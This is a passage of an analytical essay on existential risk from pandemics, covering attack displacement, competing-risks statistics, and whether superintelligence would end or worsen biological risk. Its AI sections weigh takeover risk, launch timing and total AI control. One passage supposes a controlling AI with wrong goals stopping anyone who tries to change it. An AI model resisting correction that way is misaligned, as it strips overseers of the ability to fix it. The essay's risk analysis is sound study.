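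Lum, Kennedy and Sherley reached a similar result in a review of five studies, summarised on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website. Tighter airport security led to about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant, so the review doesn't establish that total attacks rose or that they stayed the same. Four of the studies used data ending in 1988, and none covered the security measures airports adopted after the September 2001 attacks.

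On Ord's figures, biosecurity would slightly raise the total risk if extinction risk moved to other weapons one for one, since the break-even point is 0.89. But *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) explains that hijacking and kidnapping were close substitutes because both could bring ransom, the release of prisoners and a lot of publicity. Someone who wants to kill everyone has far fewer alternatives. Small groups can't easily obtain a nuclear arsenal, and a bomb or a shooting would not cause extinction. If one in twenty of the blocked attackers who would have caused extinction found another way to cause it, each point off b would still lower the total by 0.81 points instead of 0.86.

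Accidents and natural outbreaks involve no attacker who could switch to another weapon. Switching is harder to rule out for states and capable AI systems, because they may have other means of mass killing. A state that gives up biological weapons might rely more on nuclear ones, although most states with the resources for an advanced biological programme would also have other reasons to want or avoid a nuclear arsenal.

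In the terrorism data, defences against one kind of attack sometimes reduced other kinds too. Enders and Sandler found that some kinds of attack were complements, which rise and fall together, and that metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They found both displacement and "diffusion of benefits", in which a defence also reduces attacks it wasn't meant to stop. They argue that displacement is far from inevitable and depends on the details of the attack.

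Attackers can also find a way round a defence without changing the kind of attack. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe how hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers used plastic guns or threatened to ignite bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. In biology, someone might evade DNA screening by buying from a company that doesn't screen orders. Such evasion means that b has fallen by less than the programme's backers think, but it doesn't raise n.

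Measures aimed at attackers, such as arrests and infiltration, avoid the problem of switching because they reduce a group's ability to mount any attack. But they can provoke retaliation. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British targets jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier average. Enders and Sandler found that neither tougher laws nor the raid noticeably reduced attacks on American interests in the long term.

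### Other ways the work could backfire

Researchers who study defences may discover or publish methods that help an attacker. This mainly raises biological risk, so the estimate of how far b falls should include it, but some methods could also be useful for other weapons. The usual response is to favour defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and clean indoor air, because developing them doesn't require anyone to find the most dangerous pathogen first. The problem remains for vaccines and treatments, which often do require work on specific threats.

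The dangers of surveillance and emergency powers could extend beyond the loss of privacy. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) discuss Bostrom's argument that preventing small groups from using catastrophic technologies may require extreme, ubiquitous surveillance. They warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They also point out that the US Patriot Act became law only 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and that the nuclear threat led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack.

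They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This may be partly because governments that were already struggling used more of their emergency powers. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, so this objection has more force for people who care about existential risk than for those who care only about extinction. The reply is that most biosecurity doesn't need this kind of monitoring. Laboratories can test sewage for a new virus without knowing who is ill, and companies can screen DNA orders without reading everyone's messages. Someone can consistently support both measures and oppose the surveillance system that Bostrom describes.

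Money for biosecurity may also come from work on other dangers, which has the same effect as displacement. On Ord's figures, the programme lowers total risk only if the same money would have taken less than 0.89 points off n for each point it takes off b. This conflict is most likely within one donor's budget. In a 2021 preprint of their critique, Cremer and Kemp reported that Open Philanthropy had given $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI. A dollar given to one of those programmes could have gone to the other. When a health ministry pays for pandemic defences, the money may come from other health services, and n need not change.

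Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, blames side effects like these partly on agencies with narrow missions, which have little reason to count harms outside their field. He recommends looking for "risk-superior moves", options that reduce several risks together. Early car airbags, for example, saved adults but killed some children, and regulators learned from those deaths that the solution was to put children in the back seat and design airbags that adjust to the passenger. Wiener accepts that nobody can learn from an extinction this way, so people have to look in advance for the side effects of precautions against it.

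### Whether separate risks are the right categories

Some critics reject the formula's starting assumption that b and n are separate. Deogin (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, imagines a deadly pandemic that spreads only because of global trade. Countries cut transport in response, and the resulting shortages combine with climate change to cause famine. Neither the disease nor the famine would have caused extinction alone, so Deogin asks which of them is the "direct" risk.

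Cremer and Kemp similarly reject Ord's division between direct risks and the factors that make them worse. They think nobody understands society well enough to separate the two, and that asking whether one hazard will kill everyone rewards whoever can tell the most complete story. They prefer to ask how much an event would raise the overall chance of extinction in a given state of the world. Both critiques borrow a scheme from climate research that separates the hazard from people's vulnerability to it, their exposure and their response. In Deogin's example of a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure.

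This approach can reveal problems that a list of hazards would miss. In a comment on Deogin's talk, Haydn Belfield cites research by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson on how island nations would cope with various disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food, but it moves that food by road and has closed its only oil refinery. A planner who studied pandemics and nuclear war separately might overlook the refinery's closure.

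Ord replied to the talk by agreeing that both approaches were useful. He prefers to start with the simplest model and add complexity only when needed to fix a glaring fault. Simple models can produce results that other people can check, whereas complex models often improve their users' intuitions in ways that are hard to explain. Deogin claims only that the simple approach is incomplete, not that it is wrong, and compares it to Newtonian physics.

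The critics are right that setting dn/db to zero is an assumption that needs a defence. But connections between dangers don't always make things worse, and Deogin's own research gives an example. If a nuclear war broke out in a world that had been cooling the climate by reflecting sunlight, Deogin reports, the sudden end of the cooling would probably moderate the war's effects slightly. Deogin also favours scenarios without probabilities. These can help people notice connections, but a funder can't use them to work out whether a programme reduces the total risk more than its alternative does.

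The separate categories may mislead more for some dangers than for others. Deogin describes Anders Sandberg's suggestion that risks form a network with a tightly connected core and a looser edge, and that treating each hazard separately works well at the edge. A pathogen that kills everyone within months would be near the edge, because other systems would have little time to affect the outcome. A pandemic that most people survive is much closer to the core, and there b and n are not very informative without an account of what happens afterwards.

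### Why a record of extinctions would not settle it

Even a large record of extinctions might not show whether the dangers are independent. The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved this in a general form in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (1975). He considered an animal exposed to several causes of death and gave each cause a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that cause were the only one. An experimenter observes only the earliest of these times and the cause of death. Tsiatis showed that this information can't determine the separate survival times unless one assumes that they are independent, and that the experiment can't directly test this assumption.

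Imagine a record of 1,000 civilisations like ours, each followed for a century. Pandemics destroy 30, other catastrophes destroy 100, and 870 survive. We want to know how many more would have survived without pandemics.

| How the dangers are related | Extra survivors without pandemics |
|---|---|
| Pandemics strike only civilisations that something else would soon have destroyed | 0 |
| The dangers are independent and equally likely at any time in the century | About 28 |
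| Pandemics strike only civilisations that nothing else would have destroyed | 30 |

All three rows are consistent with the same numbers of deaths and survivors. Knowing the exact date of each extinction wouldn't help, because for any set of dependent causes there is an independent set that would produce the same dates and causes. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, by Bedford and Meilijson, describes the same problem for a machine that can break down in two ways. Engineers see when the machine stopped and which part failed, but not when the other part would have failed.

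*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which researchers can separate the risks if they also have data on other characteristics of each case. A medical researcher might have such data for thousands of patients, but a researcher studying human extinction has only one case, humanity, which hasn't died out.

The evidence therefore has to come from studying mechanisms and disasters that people survive. Researchers could count kidnappings after 1973 because records continued after hijackings were prevented. They can also compare how countries with and without food reserves or well-rehearsed emergency plans cope with wars, droughts and epidemics, and then judge how much of the pattern would hold if a disaster hit every country at once.

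## Whether advanced AI would remove the remaining risks

Wisdom, economic growth and settlements on other planets would all take a long time to make humanity safe, if they ever did. Advanced AI might do it much sooner. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) considers a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He expects it to quickly develop most of the technologies we can foresee, including cures for disease and weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. If its designers gave it benevolent goals, he argues, it could reduce or eliminate the other threats to humanity's survival.

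The order in which technologies arrive would then affect the total risk. Bostrom assumes that if people can build a superintelligence, somebody eventually will, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. He compares this with advanced nanotechnology, which people could use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, humanity may avoid the danger from nanotechnology. Bostrom concludes that total risk seems lowest if people build a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

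Engineered pandemics can take the place of nanotechnology in this argument. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 10% from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. The combined risk is 13% if humanity faces both dangers, and 10% if superintelligence comes first and removes the biological one. Hurrying to build superintelligence therefore lowers the total risk by at most three percentage points, and that benefit disappears if haste raises the risk from AI to 13%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that Ord's 10% already assumes a serious effort to make AI safe, so haste could easily raise the risk that much.

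Biosecurity can provide some of the same benefit without speeding up AI development, by lowering the chance that a pandemic kills everyone before advanced AI arrives.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. The Effective Altruism Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a certain condition, and a step risk as one that comes from moving to a new condition. A state risk grows with the time spent in the condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The size of a step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The creation of the first superintelligence is probably the clearest example of a step risk.

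Delaying superintelligence adds to the state risks, but it may reduce the step risk if people use the time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the two effects. Its guesses are that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would remove about one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

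That comparison leaves out dangerous new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, total about 8% for the century, close to his figure for AI. Spread evenly over the century, this is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so waiting still looks better by a factor of more than ten. But this result depends on the guess that alignment research removes one point of risk a year. If it removed only 0.05 points, each year of delay would raise total risk.

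*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats engineered pandemics as a step risk, because the danger begins when the technology arrives. This seems only partly right. Once many people can make a lethal pathogen, there is some chance each year that one of them will, which makes it a state risk. Defences built before a successful superintelligence would achieve nothing if the dangerous technology would arrive only afterwards, but if the danger is already here, the risk accumulates every year until the superintelligence removes it.

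By 2014 Bostrom had become less eager for AI to arrive quickly. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of part of his book, explains that he considered the state risks of a world without AI low compared with the step risk from AI. Kenzi Amodei raises the "Great Filter", whatever obstacle explains why we see no other civilisations spreading through space, as a reason for doubt. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, the ordinary dangers of a technological civilisation could be larger than they look.

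The book also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If people delay hazardous biology and advance biosecurity, superintelligence can arrive before the worst biological dangers without reducing the time available to make AI safe.

### Surviving until AI arrives

Suppose a superintelligence arrives T years from now. With probability q it ends the danger for good, which means that it doesn't kill everyone itself and that it prevents extinction from any other cause. Otherwise humanity goes extinct sooner or later. Until the superintelligence arrives, a biological catastrophe has a chance h of causing extinction each year, and all other dangers together have a chance m. Humanity's chance of lasting survival is then about

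q(1 − h − m)^T

If a biosecurity programme cuts h by a fraction f throughout those years, and the risks are small, the chance of eventual extinction falls by about

f × h × T × q

The first three terms together give the chance that the programme prevents a lethal pandemic before the superintelligence arrives. The last term gives the chance that humanity, once saved, survives in the long term.

Suppose h is 0.03% a year, or about 3% a century, which is close to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. If the programme cuts this by 10% and q is 0.5, eventual extinction risk falls by 0.015 percentage points when T is 10 years and by 0.075 points when T is 50. The programme would then have about a 1 in 6,700 chance of preventing eventual extinction in the first case and 1 in 1,300 in the second.

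The assumption that makes surviving the next few decades so valuable also limits which kinds of biosecurity can help. If superintelligence arrives in T years, a programme that takes d years to start working has only T − d years to prevent anything. With superintelligence ten years away, a stockpile of protective equipment ready in two years keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were ready now. A new kind of vaccine ready in 12 years comes too late to affect the result, unless the superintelligence fails to remove the biological danger.

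The approximation leaves out the chance that something else kills everyone first. With m at 1% a year, humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 years, and the gain over that time falls from 0.075 points to about 0.045. The approximation also does not count the extra years people live in futures that end in extinction anyway, or any effect a pandemic short of extinction might have on how carefully people build AI.

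T and q may also be related. If slower progress gives researchers more time to make AI safe, long waits will tend to go with high values of q. Suppose there is an even chance that T is 10 and q is 0.2, and an even chance that T is 50 and q is 0.8. Putting the averages into the formula gives a gain of 0.045 points, but calculating each case separately and then averaging gives 0.063. Biosecurity helps more in this example because humanity has better prospects in the future with the longer wait.

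### When AI might arrive

Forecasts of T differ by decades. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by 2041. Its July 2026 list of AGI questions shows a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Part of the gap probably comes from the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

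AGI might not be able to end extinction risk, so T could be longer than these forecasts suggest. In 2003, Bostrom thought that the last stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days. Experts surveyed in 2014 gave only a 10% chance that it would take less than two years, and a 75% chance that it would take less than 30.

T also depends on policy. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a widely read warning about AI in 2025, now wants the world to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

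The table below treats these dates as arrival dates for a superintelligence that could end the danger, with h, f and q as before.

| Arrival | T | Gain if the programme works at once | Gain if it takes ten years to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 6 years | 0.009 points | None |
| 2040 | 14 years | 0.021 points | 0.006 points |
| 2050 | 24 years | 0.036 points | 0.021 points |
| 2076 | 50 years | 0.075 points | 0.060 points |

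Someone who expects advanced AI soon but isn't certain should still give weight to later dates. If it is equally likely to arrive in 2032 or 2076, the programme that works at once gains 0.042 points, nearly 90% of which comes from the 2076 case. The programme that takes ten years to start gains 0.030 points, all from the 2076 case.

### How long to wait

The arrival model takes T as given. If people could choose when to launch a superintelligence, they would have to weigh the risk of launching against the risk of waiting, and biosecurity would affect that choice.

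*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* works out the best time. Let p be the chance that a launch today would cause extinction, and λ the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. Waiting a year costs humanity a fraction λ of its chance of reaching the launch, but safety research raises the chance that the launch succeeds, 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as 1 − p grows each year by a larger fraction than λ. If research removes about a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, the best time to launch is when

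p = λ / (λ + 0.1)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, people should wait to launch advanced AI until the launch risk falls to about 1%. With a background risk of 1% a year, they should accept a launch risk of about 9%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the wait is about 30 years at the lower background risk and about eight years at the higher one.

Reducing biological risk therefore makes it safer to wait before launching advanced AI, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also argues. If the reduction is small, safer waiting adds almost nothing to the direct benefit, because launching slightly before or after the best date hardly changes the chance of survival. It could add more if biosecurity removed a large part of the background risk.

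The formula also shows why real launches may come too early. A government that fears nuclear attack might face a 1% yearly risk of its own destruction while humanity faces only 0.1%. The government would be willing to launch at a risk of 9%, but humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Better safety methods can then backfire, because if they cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government stops waiting and launches.

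Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much more impatient because he counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because it could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. When he allows for safety research, he usually finds it best to delay by a few years at most. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of argument for speed abhorrent in the present circumstances.

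Bostrom's result doesn't show how to minimise extinction risk, since an AI launch that would probably kill everyone could pass his test. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work. But his assumptions give people who care only about those now alive a strong reason to prevent pandemics before the launch. If the launch has an even chance of success, someone who dies in a pandemic just before it loses about 700 expected years of life.

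### Whether AI could end the danger

The value of q depends on what a superintelligence would have to do to prevent extinction for good. Thorstad suggests in a footnote that it could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. It could instead invent defences that make such control unnecessary. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, help countries avoid war and predict the consequences of major decisions.

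Defences would have to keep up with new threats indefinitely, including threats that AI makes possible. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that superintelligence could lead to the discovery of a biological or nanotechnological "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. They think that stopping people from building one could require extreme new forms of global agreement, surveillance and restraint, such as central control of the technology or monitoring that detects and stops any attempt to use it.

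Dickens (2026) argues in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* that AI can speed up biology without increasing extinction risk only if it completely controls what people do with the results. That probably means humans no longer take part in science. On this view, if people stay in charge, some of them can still build weapons. An elected government could control the AI while the AI controls everyone else, but Dickens thinks that would be close to totalitarianism, with people free only when they vote.

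He also thinks nobody knows what to ask of an obedient superintelligence. People could ask it to work out its own instructions, but they would first have to explain how to judge those instructions, and they might not be able to tell whether its answer was right.

A commenter on Dickens's essay agrees that total control may be the only permanent solution but thinks that partial measures could give us a lot more time. Developers could train AI specifically for defence, and governments could use it to detect early signs of a biological threat. A system that can monitor only biological hazards, with outside checks on its use, would be less frightening than general surveillance. In the arrival model, such measures would mostly reduce h, and would raise q only if they led to a permanent solution.

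A large reduction in risk isn't enough for q. If AI lowered extinction risk from 20% a century to 1%, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years and would still go extinct eventually. The formula counts this as a failure, even though the extra centuries would be worth a great deal.

Thorstad's doubts about a lasting fall in risk also apply to AI, though his worries about impatient voters, selfish countries and careless later generations apply less strongly. A superintelligence with the right goals could be as patient as its designers wanted, and it could enforce rules for as long as it existed. It would avoid those problems by taking decisions away from voters, countries and future generations, which would require the kind of power that Dickens fears. Thorstad's point that future technologies are likely to be more destructive than today's still applies fully, because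 AI could make them arrive sooner.

Whoever held that power could also misuse it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that empowering a global government to prevent dangerous inventions would probably raise existential risk overall. If a controlling AI had the wrong goals, it might be impossible to correct them, because an AI strong enough to stop every attacker could probably also stop anyone who tried to change it.

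The value of q depends on whether the risk is extinction or existential catastrophe, because a permanent tyranny could be very effective at keeping people alive but would still be an existential catastrophe. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of ending extinction risk, but one in five of those futures is a permanent tyranny. Then q is 0.5 for extinction and 0.4 for existential catastrophe, and the ten-year biosecurity programme lowers eventual extinction risk by 0.015 points and eventual existential risk by 0.012 points.

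None of this gives a number for q. Setting it near 1 would require confidence that people can align a superintelligence, that it can protect everyone permanently, and that nobody will use it to oppress the rest, while setting it near 0 would require confidence that at least one of these will fail. No evidence supports the 0.5 used in the examples, but the benefit is proportional to q, so readers can substitute their own figure.

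### Whether AI raises biological risk first

AI could also raise h before lowering it. Dickens argues that nobody today, even at the forefront of biology, could make a pathogen that kills everyone, because humanity lacks the necessary understanding. He expects that humanity would gain this understanding within about a century without AI. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, such a pathogen could become possible by 2036.

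Refusing to help with weapons wouldn't prevent this. Dickens notes that people can get around the refusals of current AI models and that at least one developer will probably release a model with weak safeguards. But he thinks the more serious problem is that AI speeds up science in general. A malicious scientist could use published discoveries without asking an AI for anything, and he doubts that people can advance biology without also learning the dangerous parts.

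Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this kind of acceleration with a scenario in which the past century's discoveries all happen within ten years. Those discoveries include penicillin and the structure of DNA, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb. People would have had far less time to regulate each danger before the next one appeared.

One commenter objects that Dickens assumes AI will speed up biology but not the institutions that manage it. The commenter's example is computer security, where AI can help attackers find flaws but also lets defenders with a short head start repair them. Another commenter thinks that defence has a natural advantage in computer security but that nobody knows whether it has one in biology, where the targets include every living thing on Earth. This commenter also thinks the United States is less prepared for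 a pandemic than it was before COVID-19.

Dickens anticipates this objection and argues that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant, because any progress from zero ability to some ability raises the risk. That is true when the danger first appears, but the size of the risk afterwards depends heavily on the defences. Someone who thinks the ability already exists would also reject the assumption that we are starting from zero. The second commenter suspects that some states have had the ability for decades and haven't used it because none of them wants to destroy the world indiscriminately. The commenter also argues that Dickens's reasoning would have justified shutting down the internet in 1995, since the internet too made dangerous knowledge easier to find.

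Even if Dickens is right, AI might not raise biological risk over the long run. AI makes the danger begin sooner, but the danger may end when a superintelligence takes control, whereas without AI it might begin later and last indefinitely. The extra risk depends on how much time passes between AI that can speed up biology and AI that can prevent its misuse. Dickens points out that a short gap keeps biological risk low but leaves little time to solve alignment, so the futures with the least biological risk also have the greatest risk of an AI takeover.

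Suppose the chance of biological extinction is 0.3% a year during the window, and the chance of a fatal AI takeover at the end is 30%. If the window lasts two years, the total biological risk is 0.6%, and humanity survives both risks in 69.6% of futures. If the window lasts 20 years and researchers use the time to halve the takeover risk to 15%, the biological risk rises to 5.8%, but humanity survives in 80.0% of futures. In this example, the longer window is better as long as the takeover risk falls below about 26%.

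Biosecurity also helps more if the window is longer. Halving the yearly biological risk raises the chance of survival by 2.4 percentage points over a 20-year window, but by only 0.2 points over a two-year one. Slowing AI down for safety therefore makes protection against pandemics more valuable.

The evidence on whether AI has already raised biological risk is limited. In a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work (Hong and colleagues, 2026), 5.2% of those with access to AI models from mid-2025 completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is about four people against five, if the groups were similar in size. So few successes can't establish that AI makes no difference. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of more than three-quarters in the success rate to almost a tripling. The trial also can't show what newer models would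 do, and it has little bearing on Dickens's argument, which concerns experts and the progress of science as a whole.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected a larger effect, with the risk of human-caused epidemics rising fivefold if AI met certain benchmarks. If h also rose fivefold, a programme that cut it by 10% would gain as much in ten years as it otherwise would in 50. However, a rise in epidemic risk is only weak evidence about h.

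Developers' assessments consider more capable attackers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial's result, since a model could help a trained team but make little difference to a beginner. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and an estimate of h would also need to include how many such teams exist and whether any of them wants to kill everyone.

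### What would change q and h

A laboratory trial with current models and experienced scientists would be more informative about h than another test of mid-2025 models. If the models greatly improved the scientists' performance, particularly on the hardest parts of the work, that would be a reason to raise h. So would faster progress in general biology, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons. Evidence that defenders can now detect and contain new pathogens faster would be a reason to lower h.

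The value of q depends partly on how people use any extra time before superintelligence. A delay until 2040 would help if alignment research advanced, but it could also leave a "hardware overhang", in which computers become so cheap and powerful that many small groups can build a superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that such groups might have no safety staff and would be harder to inspect. Slowing hardware progress as well would avoid the overhang. Effective international inspections of AI or biology would also raise q, especially if they could catch dangerous projects without watching everyone.

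Some events would change both h and q. A great-power war before superintelligence arrived, for example, would raise h by giving governments more reason to build biological weapons, and lower q by making them less willing to take time to test AI.

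## What this means for near-term risk work

Near-term risk work lowers the chance of catastrophe within the next few decades. Its funders have to choose between, say, a stockpile that could be ready in two years and a treaty that might take thirty, or between a defence against disease alone and one that would also help after a nuclear war. The best choice depends on how long the danger lasts and what else threatens humanity.

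### One programme in four situations

The table uses the programme from the simplified example, which cuts biological extinction risk from 2% to 1% for one century. Background risk this century is 10% in every row except the third.

| Situation | Fall in this century's total risk | What the programme buys | Work that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same total risk in every century | 0.9 points | About 7.6 years of expected survival, and no lasting fall | Measures that last, even slow ones |
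| No risk after this century | 0.9 points | A lasting fall of 0.9 points | Fast measures |
| A 90% background risk this century, then none | 0.1 points | A lasting fall of 0.1 points, and perhaps some extra decades | Fast measures, and any that also work against the other danger |
| Background risk moves by half a point, then no risk | 1.4 points if it falls, 0.4 if it rises | A lasting fall of the same size | General measures |

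If the danger never ends, the programme can only delay extinction, and lasting protection would delay it longer. Halving biological risk in every century, instead of just this one, would add about 70 years to humanity's expected future. If that permanent protection took 50 years to arrive, humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving to use it, so the gain would fall only to about 66 years. Treaties, laboratory inspections and building standards for clean air could therefore be worth a long wait, though they need continued funding. Work on the other dangers has more potential in this case, since permanently halving them would add about 600 years.

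If the dangerous period has an end date, whether because of superintelligence or anything else, quick measures become preferable to slow ones. If humanity becomes safe in 20 years, a treaty that takes effect after 15 years covers only the last quarter of the dangerous period. A measure that only reduces biological risk can still do well if it removes enough risk in time.

If something else will almost certainly kill everyone this century, a programme to reduce biological risk does little to improve humanity's chances of long-term survival. It could still greatly benefit people alive today. If it prevents a lethal pandemic in 2040 and the other catastrophe happens in 2070, billions of people gain up to 30 years of life.

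If spillovers are large, a funder has reason to favour general measures such as food reserves and to check for displacement. But in the table's example, the programme still lowers total extinction risk even when background risk rises by half a point.

A funder who doesn't know which situation is real can weight each by its probability. With a 50% chance of constant risk, a 30% chance that the danger ends after this century and a 20% chance of near-certain extinction from another cause, the expected lasting fall in extinction risk is 0.29 points. That is about a third of the 0.9 points that the programme takes off this century's risk in the first two situations. More than nine-tenths of the lasting fall comes from the situation where the danger ends after this century. So a funder who cares mainly about lasting survival should favour fast work, even without being confident that the danger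 will end soon.

### Counting only the people a pandemic would kill

Some people will distrust any argument that depends on the distant future. They can count only the deaths that a programme prevents.

Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that kills one billion people, and the $250 billion health programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered removes 1% of that chance. The programme then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion people, which is 100,000 lives in expectation, at $2.5 million each.

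That is cheap by the standards of a rich government. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Economists derive this figure, called the value of a statistical life, from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death.

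The pandemic programme is expensive for a donor. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost of about $4,000 per life saved for the malaria medicine it funded between 2022 and 2024. At a round figure of $5,000 for the leading global health charities, the pandemic programme costs 500 times as much per life. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the grantmaker (formerly Open Philanthropy) had committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and believed this had saved over 100,000 lives. Saving 100,000 lives through the pandemic programme would cost $250 billion.

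Health charities could save lives for $4,000 each with a donor's million dollars, but not with $250 billion. At that price, $250 billion would save more than 60 million people, and malaria kills about 600,000 a year.

The 1% cut is probably too pessimistic for a pandemic that kills a billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose it for pathogens designed to cause extinction, and assumed that the same programme would prevent 20% of the deaths from ordinary biological attacks. A pandemic of this size lies somewhere between those two cases.

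The assumed risk, which implies an average of 100,000 deaths a year, may also be too low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that biological catastrophes would kill 0.0021% of humanity each year based on the superforecasters' forecasts in the 2022 tournament, and 0.0385% based on the experts'. With eight billion people alive, those are about 170,000 and 3.1 million deaths a year. If these rates held for a century, the programme's cost per life would be as follows.

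| Source of the risk | Cost per life with a 1% cut | Cost per life with a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | $2.5 million | $125,000 |
| Superforecasters | $1.5 million | $74,000 |
| Experts | $81,000 | $4,100 |

Every figure is below the lowest official American value of a life, but only the last is comparable to the cost of saving a life with malaria medicine. That figure combines the highest forecast with a 20% cut, which is optimistic if most of the deaths would come from carefully designed pathogens.

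The worst events may account for most of the expected deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite studies of past terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, in which an attack with ten times as many deaths was about a third as likely. If that pattern continued at larger scales, attacks ten times as large would account for about three times as many expected deaths. Someone who counted only present lives would then also want to focus on the largest pandemics. But the pattern comes from attacks that killed very few people, and nobody knows whether it extends to events that kill a billion.

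Slowing all of biology would be a poor way to save these lives. *The Returns to Science* finds that the benefits of scientific progress outweigh the added biological danger on either group's forecasts, although in the most pessimistic case the danger cancels about 28% of the benefits. To cancel all of them, the danger would have to be about four times as large as the experts forecast. Narrower measures, such as DNA screening or safer laboratories, give up much less of the benefit.

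### Why later extinction risk matters less here

Thorstad's correction for later risks was large because it removed centuries from the future that would be saved. The correction is much smaller when the benefit is only the rest of one person's life. Someone with 50 years left can still expect to live about 47 of them if total extinction risk is 20% a century, and about 30 if it is 90%. The cost per life-year rises by about 6% in the first case and by about two-thirds in the second.

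Counting fewer future people weakens the case for preventing extinction specifically. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their estimates with a discount rate of 5% a year, which gives people in distant centuries almost no weight. With the Oxford conference survey's risk estimates, saving a life-year then costs between $1,300 and $52,000, less than the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care. It costs $190,000 to $500,000 with their model of wars and terrorism, and $330,000 to $16 million with their model of pathogen research. These figures leave out the benefit of preventing pandemics that most people would survive.

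### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending, even if future generations count for nothing. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. Since at least five people in nine would die, each American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Allowing for Americans who die of other causes first hardly changes the result.

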